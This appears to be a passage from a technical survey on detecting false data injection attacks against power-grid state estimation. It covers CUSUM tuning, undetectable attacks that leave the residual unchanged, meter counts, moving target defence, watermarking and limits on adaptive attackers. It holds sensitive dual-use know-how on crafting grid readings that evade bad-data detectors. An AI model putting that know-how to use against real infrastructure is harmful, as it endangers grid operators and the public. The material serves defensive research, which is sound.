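The bias must be larger than the mean of J when nothing is wrong. With a smaller bias, S would grow on average at every check and eventually cross any threshold, causing a false alarm. That mean is m − n for a control room's static estimate and the number of sensors for a Kalman filter.

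Murguia and Ruths, who use such a filter, prove that any bias above the mean keeps the average of S² finite, whatever the threshold. To show how sharp the limit is, they simulated a chemical reactor with three sensors for 5,000 steps, without resetting S after alarms. They tried biases of 0.85, 0.95 and 1.05 times the mean, and only 1.05 kept S bounded. With a bias of 0.95 times the mean, S grows by 0.15 per step on average, or about 750 over the whole run.

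A bias just above the mean makes the test sensitive to small changes, including errors in the noise model. If every meter is 5 per cent noisier than its stated σᵢ, the mean of J rises by about 10 per cent and exceeds a bias of 1.05 times the old mean. With three sensors, S would then gain about 0.16 per check and cross even a threshold of 100 within about 630 checks. An operator who is unsure of the noise level needs a larger bias, which makes small errors slower to detect.

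### Setting the threshold

No simple formula gives T for a J-driven CUSUM, so Murguia and Ruths compute it with a method that Brook and Evans published in 1972. It works because the next value of S depends only on the present value and the new J, which makes S a Markov chain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to h into N narrow intervals, each 2h/(2N − 1) wide except the lowest, which is half as wide. Add one more state for an alarm.
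2. Use the chi-squared distribution to find the probability of moving from each interval to every other. A move of j intervals upwards means that J − b lies within half an interval width of j widths.
3. Collect the probabilities of moving between the N intervals in a matrix R, leaving out the alarm state. The average wait from any interval is one check plus the average wait from wherever S goes next. In matrix form this is μ = 1 + Rμ, so μ = (I − R)⁻¹1, where 1 is a column of ones. The first entry of μ is T, the average wait when S starts at zero.
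4. Raise or lower h and repeat until T has the desired value.

The result approaches the exact value as the number of intervals, N, grows. In the triangle, J has one degree of freedom. With b = 2, h = 4 and N = 1, the calculation ignores accumulation and reduces to a chi-squared test with a threshold of b + h = 6, which gives T = 70. With two intervals T falls to 54, and with three it is still about 54.

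Murguia and Ruths checked the method by simulating the three-sensor reactor. The table gives the thresholds from the method for two target false-alarm rates, and the false-alarm rates measured in simulation.

| Bias b | h for a 2% rate | Simulated rate | h for a 10% rate | Simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × mean (3.15) | 12.32 | 1.96% | 3.96 | 8.99% |
| 1.15 × mean (3.45) | 10.03 | 1.84% | 3.37 | 8.85% |
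| 2 × mean (6) | 4.10 | 2.02% | 0.25 | 9.53% |

Most of the simulated rates are slightly below their targets, in large part because the detector uses the check after each alarm to reset S to zero and ignores that check's J. A cycle meant to last 10 checks therefore lasts 11, which gives a rate of 9.1 per cent instead of 10. The extra check has little effect when the target is 2 per cent.

The table also shows how b and h together determine the test's sensitivity. With the bias at 6, a single J above 10.1 sets off the alarm from S = 0, close to the chi-squared test's threshold of 9.84 for the same rate. With the bias at 3.15, a single J has to exceed 15.5, but a steady error that raises the mean of J by more than 0.15 makes S climb. A rate of 2 per cent means a T of only 50 checks, much too short for a control room, but the same calculation works for longer intervals.

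### A fixed window

An operator can also add up J over only the last ℓ checks. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies this windowed chi-squared test. When the values of J are independent, their sum over the window has a chi-squared distribution with ℓ times as many degrees of freedom, so the threshold comes from the same tables as before. With three sensors and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 7.81 for a single check, 21.03 for a window of 4 (5.26 per check) and 179.58 for a window of 50 (3.59 per check). As the window grows, the threshold per check approaches 3, the mean of J, which is also the lower limit for the CUSUM bias.

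Longer windows help detect steady errors because the error's contribution grows in proportion to ℓ, while the random variation grows only with its square root. In the triangle, using a window of four checks that all contain a 3σ error raises the 5 per cent test's chance of catching it from 41 to about 80 per cent. But longer windows make brief errors harder to detect. In the window of 50, if 49 values of J are average, the remaining one has to exceed about 32.6 to cause an alarm, compared with 7.81 in the ordinary test.

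The operator has to choose the window in advance, whereas CUSUM in effect looks back to the last time S was zero. Because neighbouring windows share all but one of their values, false alarms come in bunches. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent still means that one check in 20 raises an alarm on average, but the bunches are on average more than 20 checks apart. Tunga and colleagues treat the rate as the inverse of the average run length, which is exact only when the checks are independent.

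### Experiments on grid models

Engineers began applying CUSUM to falsified grid readings around 2011, when *Defending False Data Injection Attack On Smart Grid Network Using Adaptive CUSUM* (Huang and Li, 2011) presented a version for state estimation. *Real-Time Detection of False Data Injection in Smart Grid Networks* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2016) added a Markov-chain model of the test, which lets an operator choose settings that meet a required false-alarm rate, a mean delay and a maximum share of attacks missed within a time limit. Huang, Tang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on several IEEE test systems, the standard model grids of power engineering.

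This kind of adaptive test does not require knowing the size of the attack in advance, but it relies on other assumptions. *Quickest Detection of Time-Varying False Data Injection Attacks in Dynamic Linear Regression* (2018) describes an earlier adaptive CUSUM, apparently the one by Huang and colleagues, which treats the grid's state as Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, and the false data as small and always positive. The assumptions about the false data help because, in the triangle, the log ratio δX − δ²/2 is close to δX for a small shift δ, so the test can add up X without knowing δ. If the attacker subtracts from the readings instead, X is negative on average and S stays near zero.

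Later designs relax these assumptions. *Quickest Detection of Time-Varying False Data Injection Attacks in Dynamic Smart Grids* allows both the state and the false data to be unknown and to change over time. The computation its algorithms require grows only in proportion to the number of meters. It also gives a threshold sufficient for any required T and an upper limit on the worst-case mean delay. These are the counterparts of Lorden's ln T and (ln T)/D. Li, Yılmaz and Wang (2014) modeled the attack differently in *Quickest detection of false data injection attack in wide-area smart grids*.

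*Quickest Attack Detection in Smart Grid Based on Sequential Monte Carlo Filtering* (2017) proposes a separate CUSUM for each of three kinds of attack: blocked communication, random corruption and false data injection. The test for false data uses the estimation error in place of the unknown attack whenever the error's squared length exceeds the smallest attack of interest. Like δ and b, this minimum lets the designer set how small an attack is worth detecting.

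Kurt and co-authors, in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018), built CUSUM-type tests on a Kalman filter. They plotted mean detection delay against the mean time between false alarms for their tests and three others. One of the three was a CUSUM that assumes no distribution for the attack, and the other two compared the readings with the filter's forecast, one by distance and one by angle. The simulated attack changed the set of falsified meters and the size of each false value at random at every step. A further experiment drew the false values uniformly between −θ and θ and varied θ from 0.009 to 0.03 while holding the false-alarm rate constant. A version with extra countermeasures against stealthy attacks did better when θ was very small, although the countermeasures slightly raised the false-alarm rate at a given threshold.

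The Kalman filter needs a known linear model of how the state changes from one step to the next, and real grids depart from such models when something breaks. Xie and colleagues point out that after a line outage the generators' inertia dominates the first response, and the readings then go through several temporary phases. A CUSUM on forecast errors would add up these deviations just as it adds up those from an attack. The random attack is also a weak test of the detector, because its false values do not depend on S.

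## False data that leaves the residual unchanged

Random false values almost always change the residual. Liu and colleagues showed in 2009, and in more detail in 2011, that an attacker who knows H can choose false values that leave the residual unchanged.

### The result and its proof

Write a for the list of amounts the attacker adds to the readings, with a zero for every meter left alone. The control room then receives z + a. If a = Hc for some list c of n numbers, the new estimate and the new residual are

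(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

In the first line, HᵀWH cancels with its inverse. The estimate moves by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes, and the residual does not change. The result holds for noise of any shape or size. Any other false data changes the residual.

Hc is the change in readings that a real change of c in the angles would cause. Dán and Sandberg explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that the false readings describe a state the grid could be in, plus the usual meter errors, and that the bad-data check responds only to readings that fit no such state. Power engineers had long known that residuals miss some errors, including some mistakes about which lines are connected. Liu and colleagues were the first to ask how an attacker could exploit this.

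Suppose the attacker changes the three readings in the triangle by (−0.1, +0.1, 0), or 10 megawatts on each of two meters. The readings change from 0.207, 0.095 and 0.296 to 0.107, 0.195 and 0.296, but their loop sum w is still 0.006 and J is still 0.12. The estimated flows were 0.205, 0.093 and 0.298, close to the true ones, and are now 0.105, 0.193 and 0.298. The estimate of θ₂ has moved by 0.1, and the estimate of θ₃ is unchanged. In the new estimate, bus 2 supplies about 9 megawatts, though it really consumes about 10.

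### Why no threshold helps

J has the same distribution with and without such an attack, so the chance of an alarm is α either way, and the attack is called hidden. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, call these attacks undetectable for this reason. If the operator of the triangle lowers η from 6.63 to 3.84, alarms rise from 1 to 5 per cent of checks whether or not anyone is falsifying readings. The power d equals α, so the share of alarms that are real is p, the share of checks under attack, and an alarm gives the operator no evidence that an attack is under way.

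Adding up the evidence over time does not help either. The residual has the same distribution before and during the attack, so the log-likelihood ratio in Page's CUSUM is always zero, and so is D. Lorden's lower limit on the delay, (ln T)/D, is therefore infinite. A CUSUM or a window that adds up J gives the same result as it would without the attack. The normalised residuals are also unchanged, so using them to search for a faulty meter does not reveal the attack.

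These conclusions hold for every test that uses only the residuals of a static estimate. A Kalman filter also compares the readings with a forecast based on earlier readings, so a sudden shift of c would show up in its residual, although a gradual shift might not.

### How many meters it takes

A false reading on a single meter rarely has the form Hc, so the attacker usually needs to change several meters. Liu and colleagues simulated how many on five IEEE test systems with 9 to 300 buses, using the DC model. The 300-bus system has 1,122 meters, which measure the power entering or leaving at every bus and the flow at both ends of every line. The table gives the results for that system.

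| What the attacker wants | Meters needed |
|---|---|
| Any error at all, with a free choice of meters | 4 |
| A chosen error in one angle, with no change to the others | about 10 in a typical case, under 40 at most |
| A chosen error in one angle, whatever happens to the others | 27 at most |
| Chosen errors in ten angles, with no change to the others | 55 to 140 |
| Any error at all, with meters picked blindly | 30% of all meters for a 60% chance |
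| A chosen error in one angle, with meters picked blindly | 70% of all meters for a chance above 60% |

The first figure was 4 in all five systems. The numbers are small because changing the angle at one bus affects only the flows on the lines that meet there and the power balance at that bus and its neighbours. If one line runs to each neighbour, a bus with d neighbours has 3d + 1 affected readings regardless of the size of the grid. That is 4 for a bus at the end of a single line and 10 for a bus with three neighbours.

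Redundant meters protect against an attacker who can't choose which meters to control. Liu and colleagues prove that an attack of the form Hc always exists when the attacker controls more than m − n meters. With m − n or fewer, whether one exists depends on which meters the attacker controls. In the triangle, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough.

### Using the tolerance below the threshold

An attacker without the right meters can still make use of the mismatch that the check tolerates. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack. It splits the false data into two parts, a = Hc + t, where t is the part that no change of state can explain. The residual becomes r + (I − K)t, so c has dropped out and only t counts. The readings are certain to pass if

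√(Σ tᵢ²/σᵢ²) ≤ √η − √J,

where J is the value before the attack. The right-hand side is the slack, the distance between ordinary noise and the alarm.

The threshold η limits t but has no effect on Hc. If the attacker's meters allow some a = Hc with c ≠ 0, the error in the estimate can be arbitrarily large, whatever the value of η. Otherwise, the largest possible error is the slack multiplied by a constant that depends on the grid and on which meters the attacker controls, so lowering η reduces the harm.

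In the triangle, an attacker who controls only the meter on line 2-3 can add at most 3.4σ to its reading without raising an alarm at η = 3.84, ignoring noise. Two-thirds of this goes into the estimate, so the estimated flow on the line is wrong by up to about 2.3 megawatts, or about 3 megawatts at η = 6.63. With a second meter, the attacker can produce an error of any size at either threshold.

Liu and colleagues also simulated attackers who controlled up to a tenth of the meters, in combinations that did not allow a = Hc. With a slack of one-tenth of the threshold, the largest combined error in the angles was below 1 in the 9-bus system and above 10 in the 300-bus system. They picked the threshold for illustration, so the comparison between grids is more informative than the individual values. Most angles in the 300-bus system could be shifted only slightly, but a few could be shifted much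 further.

### Does the attacker need to know the whole grid?

An attacker with an outdated H produces false data that doesn't fit the current grid. The mismatch enters t, which the detector compares with the threshold, and grows in proportion to c, so large attacks would set off the alarm.

However, the attacker only needs an accurate model of the part of the grid under attack. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, prove that the same false data stays undetectable after a change elsewhere in the network if the change does not affect the flow readings the attacker falsifies. Margossian, Sayed and colleagues (2019), in *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation*, show on the IEEE 14-bus system that knowing one part of the grid can be enough. A later section covers attackers who learn the model from past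 readings.

The attacker must also gain access to enough meters, and the number needed depends on the reading being falsified. Teixeira and colleagues calculated the minimum for each reading in a 27-bus network. It was 3 or 4 meters for about a third of the readings and 6 to 10 for another third. For the rest, it was more than 20 or no attack was possible. Adding meters raised these numbers but did not make any vulnerable reading safe. Meters in the same substation tend to send their readings through one device, so an attacker may need fewer break-ins than meters. Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2011 that practical obstacles kept such attacks from being an immediate threat.

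### Does it work outside the DC model?

False data computed from a DC model leaves some residual in an estimator that uses the AC model, and it was unclear how much a real estimator would tolerate. Teixeira and colleagues tested this on commercial control-room software running a virtual network. The estimator solved the nonlinear equations and tested the largest normalised residual. They computed the false data from a DC model that ignored the grid's present state, voltage differences and line losses. The false data targeted the flow on a line, nominally 260 megawatts.

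When they falsified only the target reading, the software accepted errors of up to 20 megawatts and removed the reading once the error exceeded 30. When they falsified seven readings consistently, errors of 50, 100 and 150 megawatts raised no bad-data alarm. At 150 megawatts, the false reading was 135.2 and the estimate 137.5, so the software accepted an error of more than half the line's nominal flow. At 200 megawatts the estimator found no solution, which control-room staff would notice. The test covered one line in one network, but it shows that the DC approximation gives little protection against errors of moderate size.

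An attacker who knows the AC equations can do better by adding h(x + c) − h(x) to the readings. This turns h(x) + e into h(x + c) + e, which is what the grid would produce without an attack in the state x + c. The attacker then has to know the present state x as well as the grid, whereas in the DC model the same Hc works in any state. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review, counts the nonlinearity as an advantage for the operator, but also cites a condition under which an attacker with imperfect knowledge stays undetected. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) reach a conclusion for AC grids similar to that of Liu and colleagues, finding that false readings that stay on the measurement manifold may be indistinguishable from normal ones.

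### Would the operators notice?

Liu and colleagues thought that experienced operators might spot the anomalies. In the triangle, an operator who knows that bus 2 is a town would not believe that it had started to supply power. This check uses knowledge of the loads that the residual does not contain, and it limits c directly, which η cannot do.

A careful attacker would keep the apparent loads plausible. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System State Estimation* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) calculates the largest real flow an attacker can cause on a line when the false data may shift loads only by a limited amount and the operator then redistributes generation based on the wrong estimate. In simulations with an AC estimator, moderate load shifts were enough to overload lines if the attacker chose the right part of the network.

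Other software may also react. In Teixeira and colleagues' experiment, the warnings from contingency analysis rose from 2 without an attack to 10 at 100 megawatts and 27 at 150. An operator might suspect the data because of this jump, but one who trusts the estimate might act on the warnings and change a healthy grid to fix a problem that does not exist.

### Protecting a basic set of meters

The operator can rule out a = Hc for any nonzero c by securing enough meters, for example with tamper-proof devices and authenticated communication. Let H_P be the rows of H that belong to the protected meters. The attacker cannot change those readings, so H_P c must be zero. If H_P has rank n, the protected meters alone determine the state, and c = 0 is the only solution. If the rank is lower, some nonzero c also satisfies the condition, and the attack is still possible. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues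 showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) that protecting a set of meters that determines the state is both necessary and sufficient to rule out these attacks.

In the triangle, any two of the three meters form a basic set. If the operator protects only the meter on line 1-3, the attack (−0.1, +0.1, 0) still works. If the operator protects two meters, the attacker controls only one, and the threshold limits the error to the 2.3 or 3 megawatts calculated above. Protecting a basic set ensures that any remaining false data changes the residual, which lowering η cannot do.

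Full protection requires securing many meters. Dán and Sandberg give 13 of 54 meters for the 14-bus system, and the same rule requires 299 of 1,122 for the 300-bus system. If securing a substation protects all its meters at once, 4 substations are enough for the 14-bus system and 34 for the 118-bus system. In their calculations, protecting a single meter brings little benefit. When they protected whole substations one at a time in the 118-bus system, attacks still took little effort until protection was almost complete, so protecting half the substations provides much less than half the security.

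An operator who cannot afford to protect a basic set of meters can still protect just the angles that matter most. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) shows how to find the smallest set of meters that protects a chosen group of angles. It turns this into a known problem about connecting points in a network at the lowest total weight, and gives an exact method and a much faster approximate one.

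### Adding phasor units

Phasor measurement units measure voltage angles directly, so they can check part of the estimate independently. A secure unit at bus 2 of the triangle would reveal the false 0.1 in θ₂, but not a false shift in θ₃ alone, which changes the readings by (0, −0.1, −0.1). In the rank condition, a secure phasor unit adds one protected row. Bobba and colleagues include independent verification of chosen states in their analysis.

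An unprotected unit only gives the attacker another reading to falsify. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* that an attacker could forge the satellite signals the units use for timing. Lakshminarayana and Yau add that the units are expensive and that much of the existing equipment will stay in service for decades.

### Changing the lines

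The operator can also make the attacker's knowledge out of date. Some transmission lines carry devices that adjust the line's reactance, which operators use to steer power flows. In moving target defence, the operator uses these devices to change H deliberately and updates the model with the new values, while the attacker still works with the old ones.

Suppose the operator raises the reactance of line 2-3 in the triangle from 1 to 1.1. Apart from noise, correct readings now satisfy z₁₂ + 1.1z₂₃ − z₁₃ = 0. The old false data (−0.1, +0.1, 0) shifts this sum by 0.01, or 0.56 standard deviations, so the 5 per cent test raises an alarm in about 9 per cent of checks. Making the false data five times as large raises the alarm rate to about 80 per cent. CUSUM can now detect the attack too. With T = 10,000 and CUSUM designed for this shift, the formula (ln T)/D gives a delay of about 59 checks for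 the smaller attack, compared with an infinite delay before the change.

Some attacks still work after the change. The false data (0.1, 0, 0.1), for example, does not involve line 2-3, so it satisfies both the old and the new condition. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report that ruling out every old attack requires at least twice as many lines, and twice as many meters, as there are states. The triangle has three lines and would need four, the 118-bus system has 186 and would need 234, and most real grids also have too few. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power Grid*, prove that the attacker can always falsify the state of a bus connected by a single line, whether or not the operator changes that line. Such an attack requires falsifying only four meters.

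Even a change in reactances that affects every old attack may barely raise the alarm rate above α, as in the example with 9 per cent. Lakshminarayana and Yau found that random changes do not guarantee detection. They look for the cheapest change that separates the old and new sets of possible readings by a required amount. Generation costs more when reactances move away from their most economical values, and they compare this extra cost to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not an attack occurs.

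*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) reports results for the 118-bus system with adjustable devices on about a fifth of the lines. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the residual test detected 98.5 per cent of attacks based on the old model when used with Xiao and Weng's method, at an extra cost of 1,700 dollars an hour. Lakshminarayana and Yau's method reached 95.7 per cent at 5,300 dollars an hour, and five other methods detected between 78 and 94 per cent. Even the cheapest of these would cost about 15 million dollars a year if used all the time. The simulated attacks were large, moving the states by at least about a tenth of their normal range, and smaller ones would be harder to detect.

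An attacker who can read the meters can eventually work out the new reactances. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite a result that learning the 14-bus system takes 500 to 1,000 sets of readings. At one set every 5 to 10 seconds, that takes between about 40 minutes and just under three hours, so the operator would have to change the reactances again about every hour. Xiao and Weng simulated an attacker who collects readings over a series of changes. Detection fell as the data accumulated, and it fell fastest when the defender always used the optimiser's plan, since similar conditions led to similar plans. Picking at random from several good plans kept detection substantially higher. A later section applies the same randomisation to the threshold.

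An operator can also change the reactances only when it suspects an attack. Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe a scheme in which an alarm from a trained detector triggers the change. Genuine readings fit the new model, but false data based on the old one is likely to raise an alarm in the residual test as well. The scheme reduces false alarms and makes the changes less frequent. Unlike a lower α, the second check adds new evidence about the readings that caused the alarm.

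### Watermarks

Watermarking adds a small random signal, known only to the operator, to the commands that control equipment. The equipment responds to the signal, so genuine readings contain a trace of it, and the operator checks the reported readings for the expected response. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars in a Visual Field* (2025) applies the method to vehicles and explains the principle for any controlled system.

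The operator can detect a trace of the signal that is smaller than the noise by collecting enough readings. If the response to the signal is a fifth as large as the ordinary noise, the signal's correlation with honest readings is about 0.2. Its correlation with an attacker's made-up readings is zero on average and varies by about 1/√N over N checks. After about 230 checks, the expected correlation for honest readings is three standard deviations above zero. A threshold on J cannot distinguish the two, because made-up readings can satisfy the physics of the grid perfectly without containing any trace of the signal.

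Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe a version for local distribution networks in which solar and battery inverters add small variations to the voltage, and a detector looks for them in each meter's readings. *PTMTD* (2026), a paper on attacks against protective relays, mentions a variant by Balahewa and colleagues that uses the natural variability of renewable generation as the watermark, so it needs no artificial signal.

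A watermark works best against an attacker who replaces readings, for example by replaying old ones. An attacker who adds a steady Hc to genuine readings leaves the response to the watermark in place, so the correlation test alone would not detect the attack. The method also needs equipment that the operator can control. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) rejects watermarking because nobody can send a test signal through a pedestrian counter. The same limit applies in a grid at any bus where only customers are connected.

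## What a threshold limits once the attacker knows it

The threshold matters again when false data changes the residual. This happens when the attacker controls too few meters for an attack of the form Hc, or when the detector compares the readings with a forecast from a Kalman filter. To avoid an alarm, the attacker then has to keep the residual within limits set by η, b and h. The attack impact is the largest error or physical deviation the attacker can cause within those limits.

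### Zero-alarm and hidden attacks

A zero-alarm attack keeps the test statistic at or below the threshold at every check, while a hidden attack triggers alarms at the usual rate. Hashemi and colleagues define both for an attacker who can read and change every sensor and knows the filter's forecast, and who can therefore choose the residual. With one sensor and η = 6.63, a zero-alarm attack can use residuals of up to 2.58 standard deviations. A hidden attack can exceed this limit by any amount at 1 per cent of checks, the usual alarm rate for this threshold, so Hashemi and colleagues consider hidden attacks more potent. One false residual of 1,000 standard deviations every 100 checks pushes the estimate as far, on average, as a residual of 10 at every check.

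The attacker gains this much only if nobody checks the size of J. At this threshold, about one false alarm in 1,300 has a J above 20, so an alarm with a J of a million would look suspicious. To stay hidden when someone checks J, the attacker must also match the J values of ordinary false alarms, which removes most of the gain.

Whether an attacker tries to trigger no alarms or to keep the alarm rate normal (a hidden attack) depends on how staff handle alarms. If they investigate every one, the attacker will want none, because even a single alarm is a risk. If alarms are so common that staff only notice changes in their rate, a hidden attack is safer, because complete silence would look odd.

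### Missing alarms as evidence

With T = 100, the probability that ordinary noise raises no alarm in 500 consecutive checks is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. A zero-alarm attack raises none in any run of 500. An operator who treats 500 checks without an alarm as a warning will get a false warning about every 15,000 checks, or every ten or eleven days at one check a minute.

Without an attack, the probability of 4.6T checks passing with no alarm is about 1 per cent. If T is 10,000, that is 46,000 checks, or 32 days. An operator who has made false alarms rare therefore learns little from their absence during the first month of an attack. The operator can shorten this wait by also counting, without raising an alarm, how often J exceeds some lower value. In the triangle, J exceeds 2.71 at 10 per cent of checks, so the probability of 44 checks in a row without such a value is only about 1 per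 cent.

*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) proposes CUSIGN, a detector that works in a similar way. It compares J with a reference value such as its median. One counter goes up by one when J is above the median and down by one when J is below, but never falls under zero. When the counter reaches 2, it raises an alarm and resets to zero. A second counter does the same for values below the median. When there is no attack, each counter raises an alarm at one check in six on average. The detector monitors both alarm rates and reports an attack if either falls below 9.9 per cent or rises above 23.5 per cent.

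Bonczek and Bezzo compared CUSIGN with a CUSUM on J, set to a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent, on a simulated ground vehicle with a falsified speed sensor. They tested a steady false signal and an alternating one. Neither raised CUSUM's alarm rate, but both pushed CUSIGN's rates out of their range. The false signals contained no noise, so they are easy to tell from genuine readings once a detector checks more than size.

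### Checking the signs of the residuals

CUSIGN still uses J, which does not show the direction of a residual. Suppose an attacker with one sensor draws residuals from the normal noise distribution but makes them all positive. J then has its usual distribution, so the chi-squared test, a CUSUM or window that adds up J, and CUSIGN all behave as if there were no attack. Yet the residual pushes the estimate in the same direction at every check, by 0.80 standard deviations on average, and no choice of η, b or h reduces this push. To detect the attack, a test has to use the signed residual.

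Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, add two such tests to an ordinary detector. Each covers a sliding window of recent residuals from one sensor. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the residuals by absolute value, then sums the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. Without an attack, the two totals are similar. The serial independence test counts runs, or stretches where the residual keeps rising or keeps falling. A window of 100 attack-free residuals has about 66 runs, and a repeating pattern usually has too many or too few.

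A simulation of a ground vehicle used a window of 100 and set every test's false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. In one attack, the false residuals leaned to one side and varied less than usual. The signed-rank test's alarm rate rose from 4 to 99.8 per cent, while CUSUM's barely changed and that of a single-moment test fell from 5.2 to 3.9 per cent. In the other attack, the residuals repeatedly rose three times and then fell once, giving about 50 runs in a window of 100. The serial independence test raised an alarm at every check, while the other tests stayed near 5 per cent. In an experiment with a real vehicle, both kinds of attack on the heading sensor steered it into a forbidden area without noticeably affecting the single-moment test.

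An attacker who knows about these monitors can adapt to them too, but the attack is then weaker. To keep the two rank totals equal, the attacker has to offset large residuals in one direction with many small ones in the other. The ranks of the k smallest of ℓ residuals add up to about k²/2, which must be half of the total of about ℓ²/2, so k is about 0.71ℓ. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo show that for long windows the attacker can push as hard as the threshold allows at no more than 29 per cent of checks, whatever the false-alarm rate. With η = 6.63, the average push falls from 2.58 to about 0.76 standard deviations. Every further test restricts the attacker in this way.

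### How tolerated errors add up

A small residual can do great harm if its effects accumulate. Murguia and Ruths calculated how much for zero-alarm attacks on a process that a Kalman filter follows. Take a process with a single state, in which a fraction f of any error in the estimate carries over to the next check. Normally the residual contains the present error, so the filter corrects it. An attacker who replaces the readings removes this correction, and the part of the error due to the attack, ε, follows

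εₖ₊₁ = f εₖ − L rₖ,

where L is the filter's gain, the weight it gives to the residual. If the attacker holds r constant and f is below 1, the size of the error approaches L|r|/(1 − f).

Let f = 0.9 and L = 0.5, and measure r in standard deviations. Under a chi-squared test with η = 6.63, the largest residual that never raises an alarm is √η, or about 2.58. If the attacker holds the residual at that limit, the error from the attack is 1.29 after one check and approaches 12.9 over time. Because the limit is √η, an operator has to cut η to a quarter to halve the long-run error.

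CUSUM limits a lasting attack differently, through b. S rises whenever J exceeds b, so an attacker can't keep J above b for long without S crossing h. The attacker can first push S up to h, but after that J has to stay at or below b, so the largest steady residual is √b. With b = 2, the long-run error is 7.1 instead of 12.9.

Murguia and Ruths prove the corresponding result for any number of states and sensors if the process is stable, meaning errors die out by themselves. The long-run error is at most K√η under chi-squared and K√b under CUSUM. The constant K depends on the process and the filter but not on the detector, so the chi-squared limit is √(η/b) times the CUSUM limit.

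The bias has to be larger than the number of sensors. With two sensors and b only just above 2, the formula gives:

| False-alarm rate | T | η | √(η/b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 2.7 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.61 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.21 | 2.1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 18.4 | 3.0 |

Murguia and Ruths write that the chi-squared limit is at least twice the CUSUM limit for false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent, and that the two limits are equal at a rate of 0.63. Their formula gives a ratio of 2.1 at 1 per cent and 1.5 at 10 per cent, with equal limits at a rate of 0.37. The factor of two fits η/b without the square root, and 0.63 is the probability that J stays below 2, whereas the false-alarm rate is the probability that J exceeds 2. CUSUM still has the lower limit at any false-alarm rate an operator would accept, and its advantage grows with T because η rises with T and b does not.

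The advantage shrinks as the number of sensors increases, because the random part of J becomes small relative to its mean and η and b become relatively closer. With 500 sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, η is about 553 and b must exceed 500, so the ratio is at most 1.05. As with detection delay, the operator of a large grid gains more from running CUSUM on individual sensors or small groups than on all sensors together.

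Murguia and Ruths checked the result on the simulated three-sensor reactor from the CUSUM section. They set both tests for a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, with b = 6 for CUSUM and η = 9.84 for chi-squared, and started the attacks after 2,000 checks. One attack spread the false residual evenly over the sensors and the other used the most harmful direction. Both attacks stayed within the limits, and the long-run error under chi-squared was 1.28 times the error under CUSUM.

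Lowering the bias to b = 3.15 would have widened the gap to a ratio of 1.77. But a lower bias requires a higher h, which lets the first false residual reach 3.9 standard deviations when S starts at zero, compared with 3.1 under chi-squared.

In a stable process the effect of that first push fades, which is why h does not appear in the long-run limit. An attacker who saves the push for the end can briefly go a little beyond that limit. In the example with f = 0.9 and b = 2, h is about 5.5 for T = 100. If the attacker holds J at b with S at zero, then uses up all of h over the last four or five checks, the error briefly reaches about 7.8 instead of 7.1. So h also matters if a short excursion can trip equipment.

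### Processes where no threshold limits the harm

If f is greater than 1, errors grow on their own, and only genuine readings keep the estimate close to the truth. Murguia and Ruths note that zero-alarm attacks can then drive the error to infinity at any threshold. If f = 1.1, L = 0.5 and the attacker sends a residual of a tenth of a standard deviation at every check, the error is about 58 standard deviations after 50 checks, though no practical test would raise an alarm over a single residual that small. Cutting η to a quarter of its value halves the largest residual the attacker can use, but the error reaches the same size only about seven checks later.

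The case f = 1 lies between the two because errors neither fade nor grow by themselves. A water tank is one example, since an error in the assumed inflow stays in the level until something removes it. Another is a grid model that forecasts each voltage angle as its last value plus a random change. A constant residual adds the same amount of error at every check. With L = 0.5, the error in the example above grows by 1.29 standard deviations per check under chi-squared and 0.71 under CUSUM. The total has no limit, but the threshold controls how fast it grows and so how long the operator has to find the attack by other means.

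### Why detection rates say little about an adaptive attacker

The usual way to compare detectors is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks detected against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues argued in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016) that this curve can't distinguish good detectors from bad ones when the attacker knows the threshold. The curve assumes that the attacks stay the same as the threshold changes, but an adaptive attacker chooses a new attack to stay below each threshold, so every detector has a detection rate of zero at every point.

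They illustrate this with a room-sized water-treatment plant in which a controller switches an acid pump on and off to keep the water's pH between 6.95 and 7.05. A false pH reading that kept the pump running set off both a single-moment test and a CUSUM. When the pump failed to follow commands but sent back false confirmation that it had, only the CUSUM raised an alarm. The CUSUM also easily detected several random attacks. An ROC curve drawn from all of these attacks would show 100 per cent detection, but only for the attacks the experimenters happened to try.

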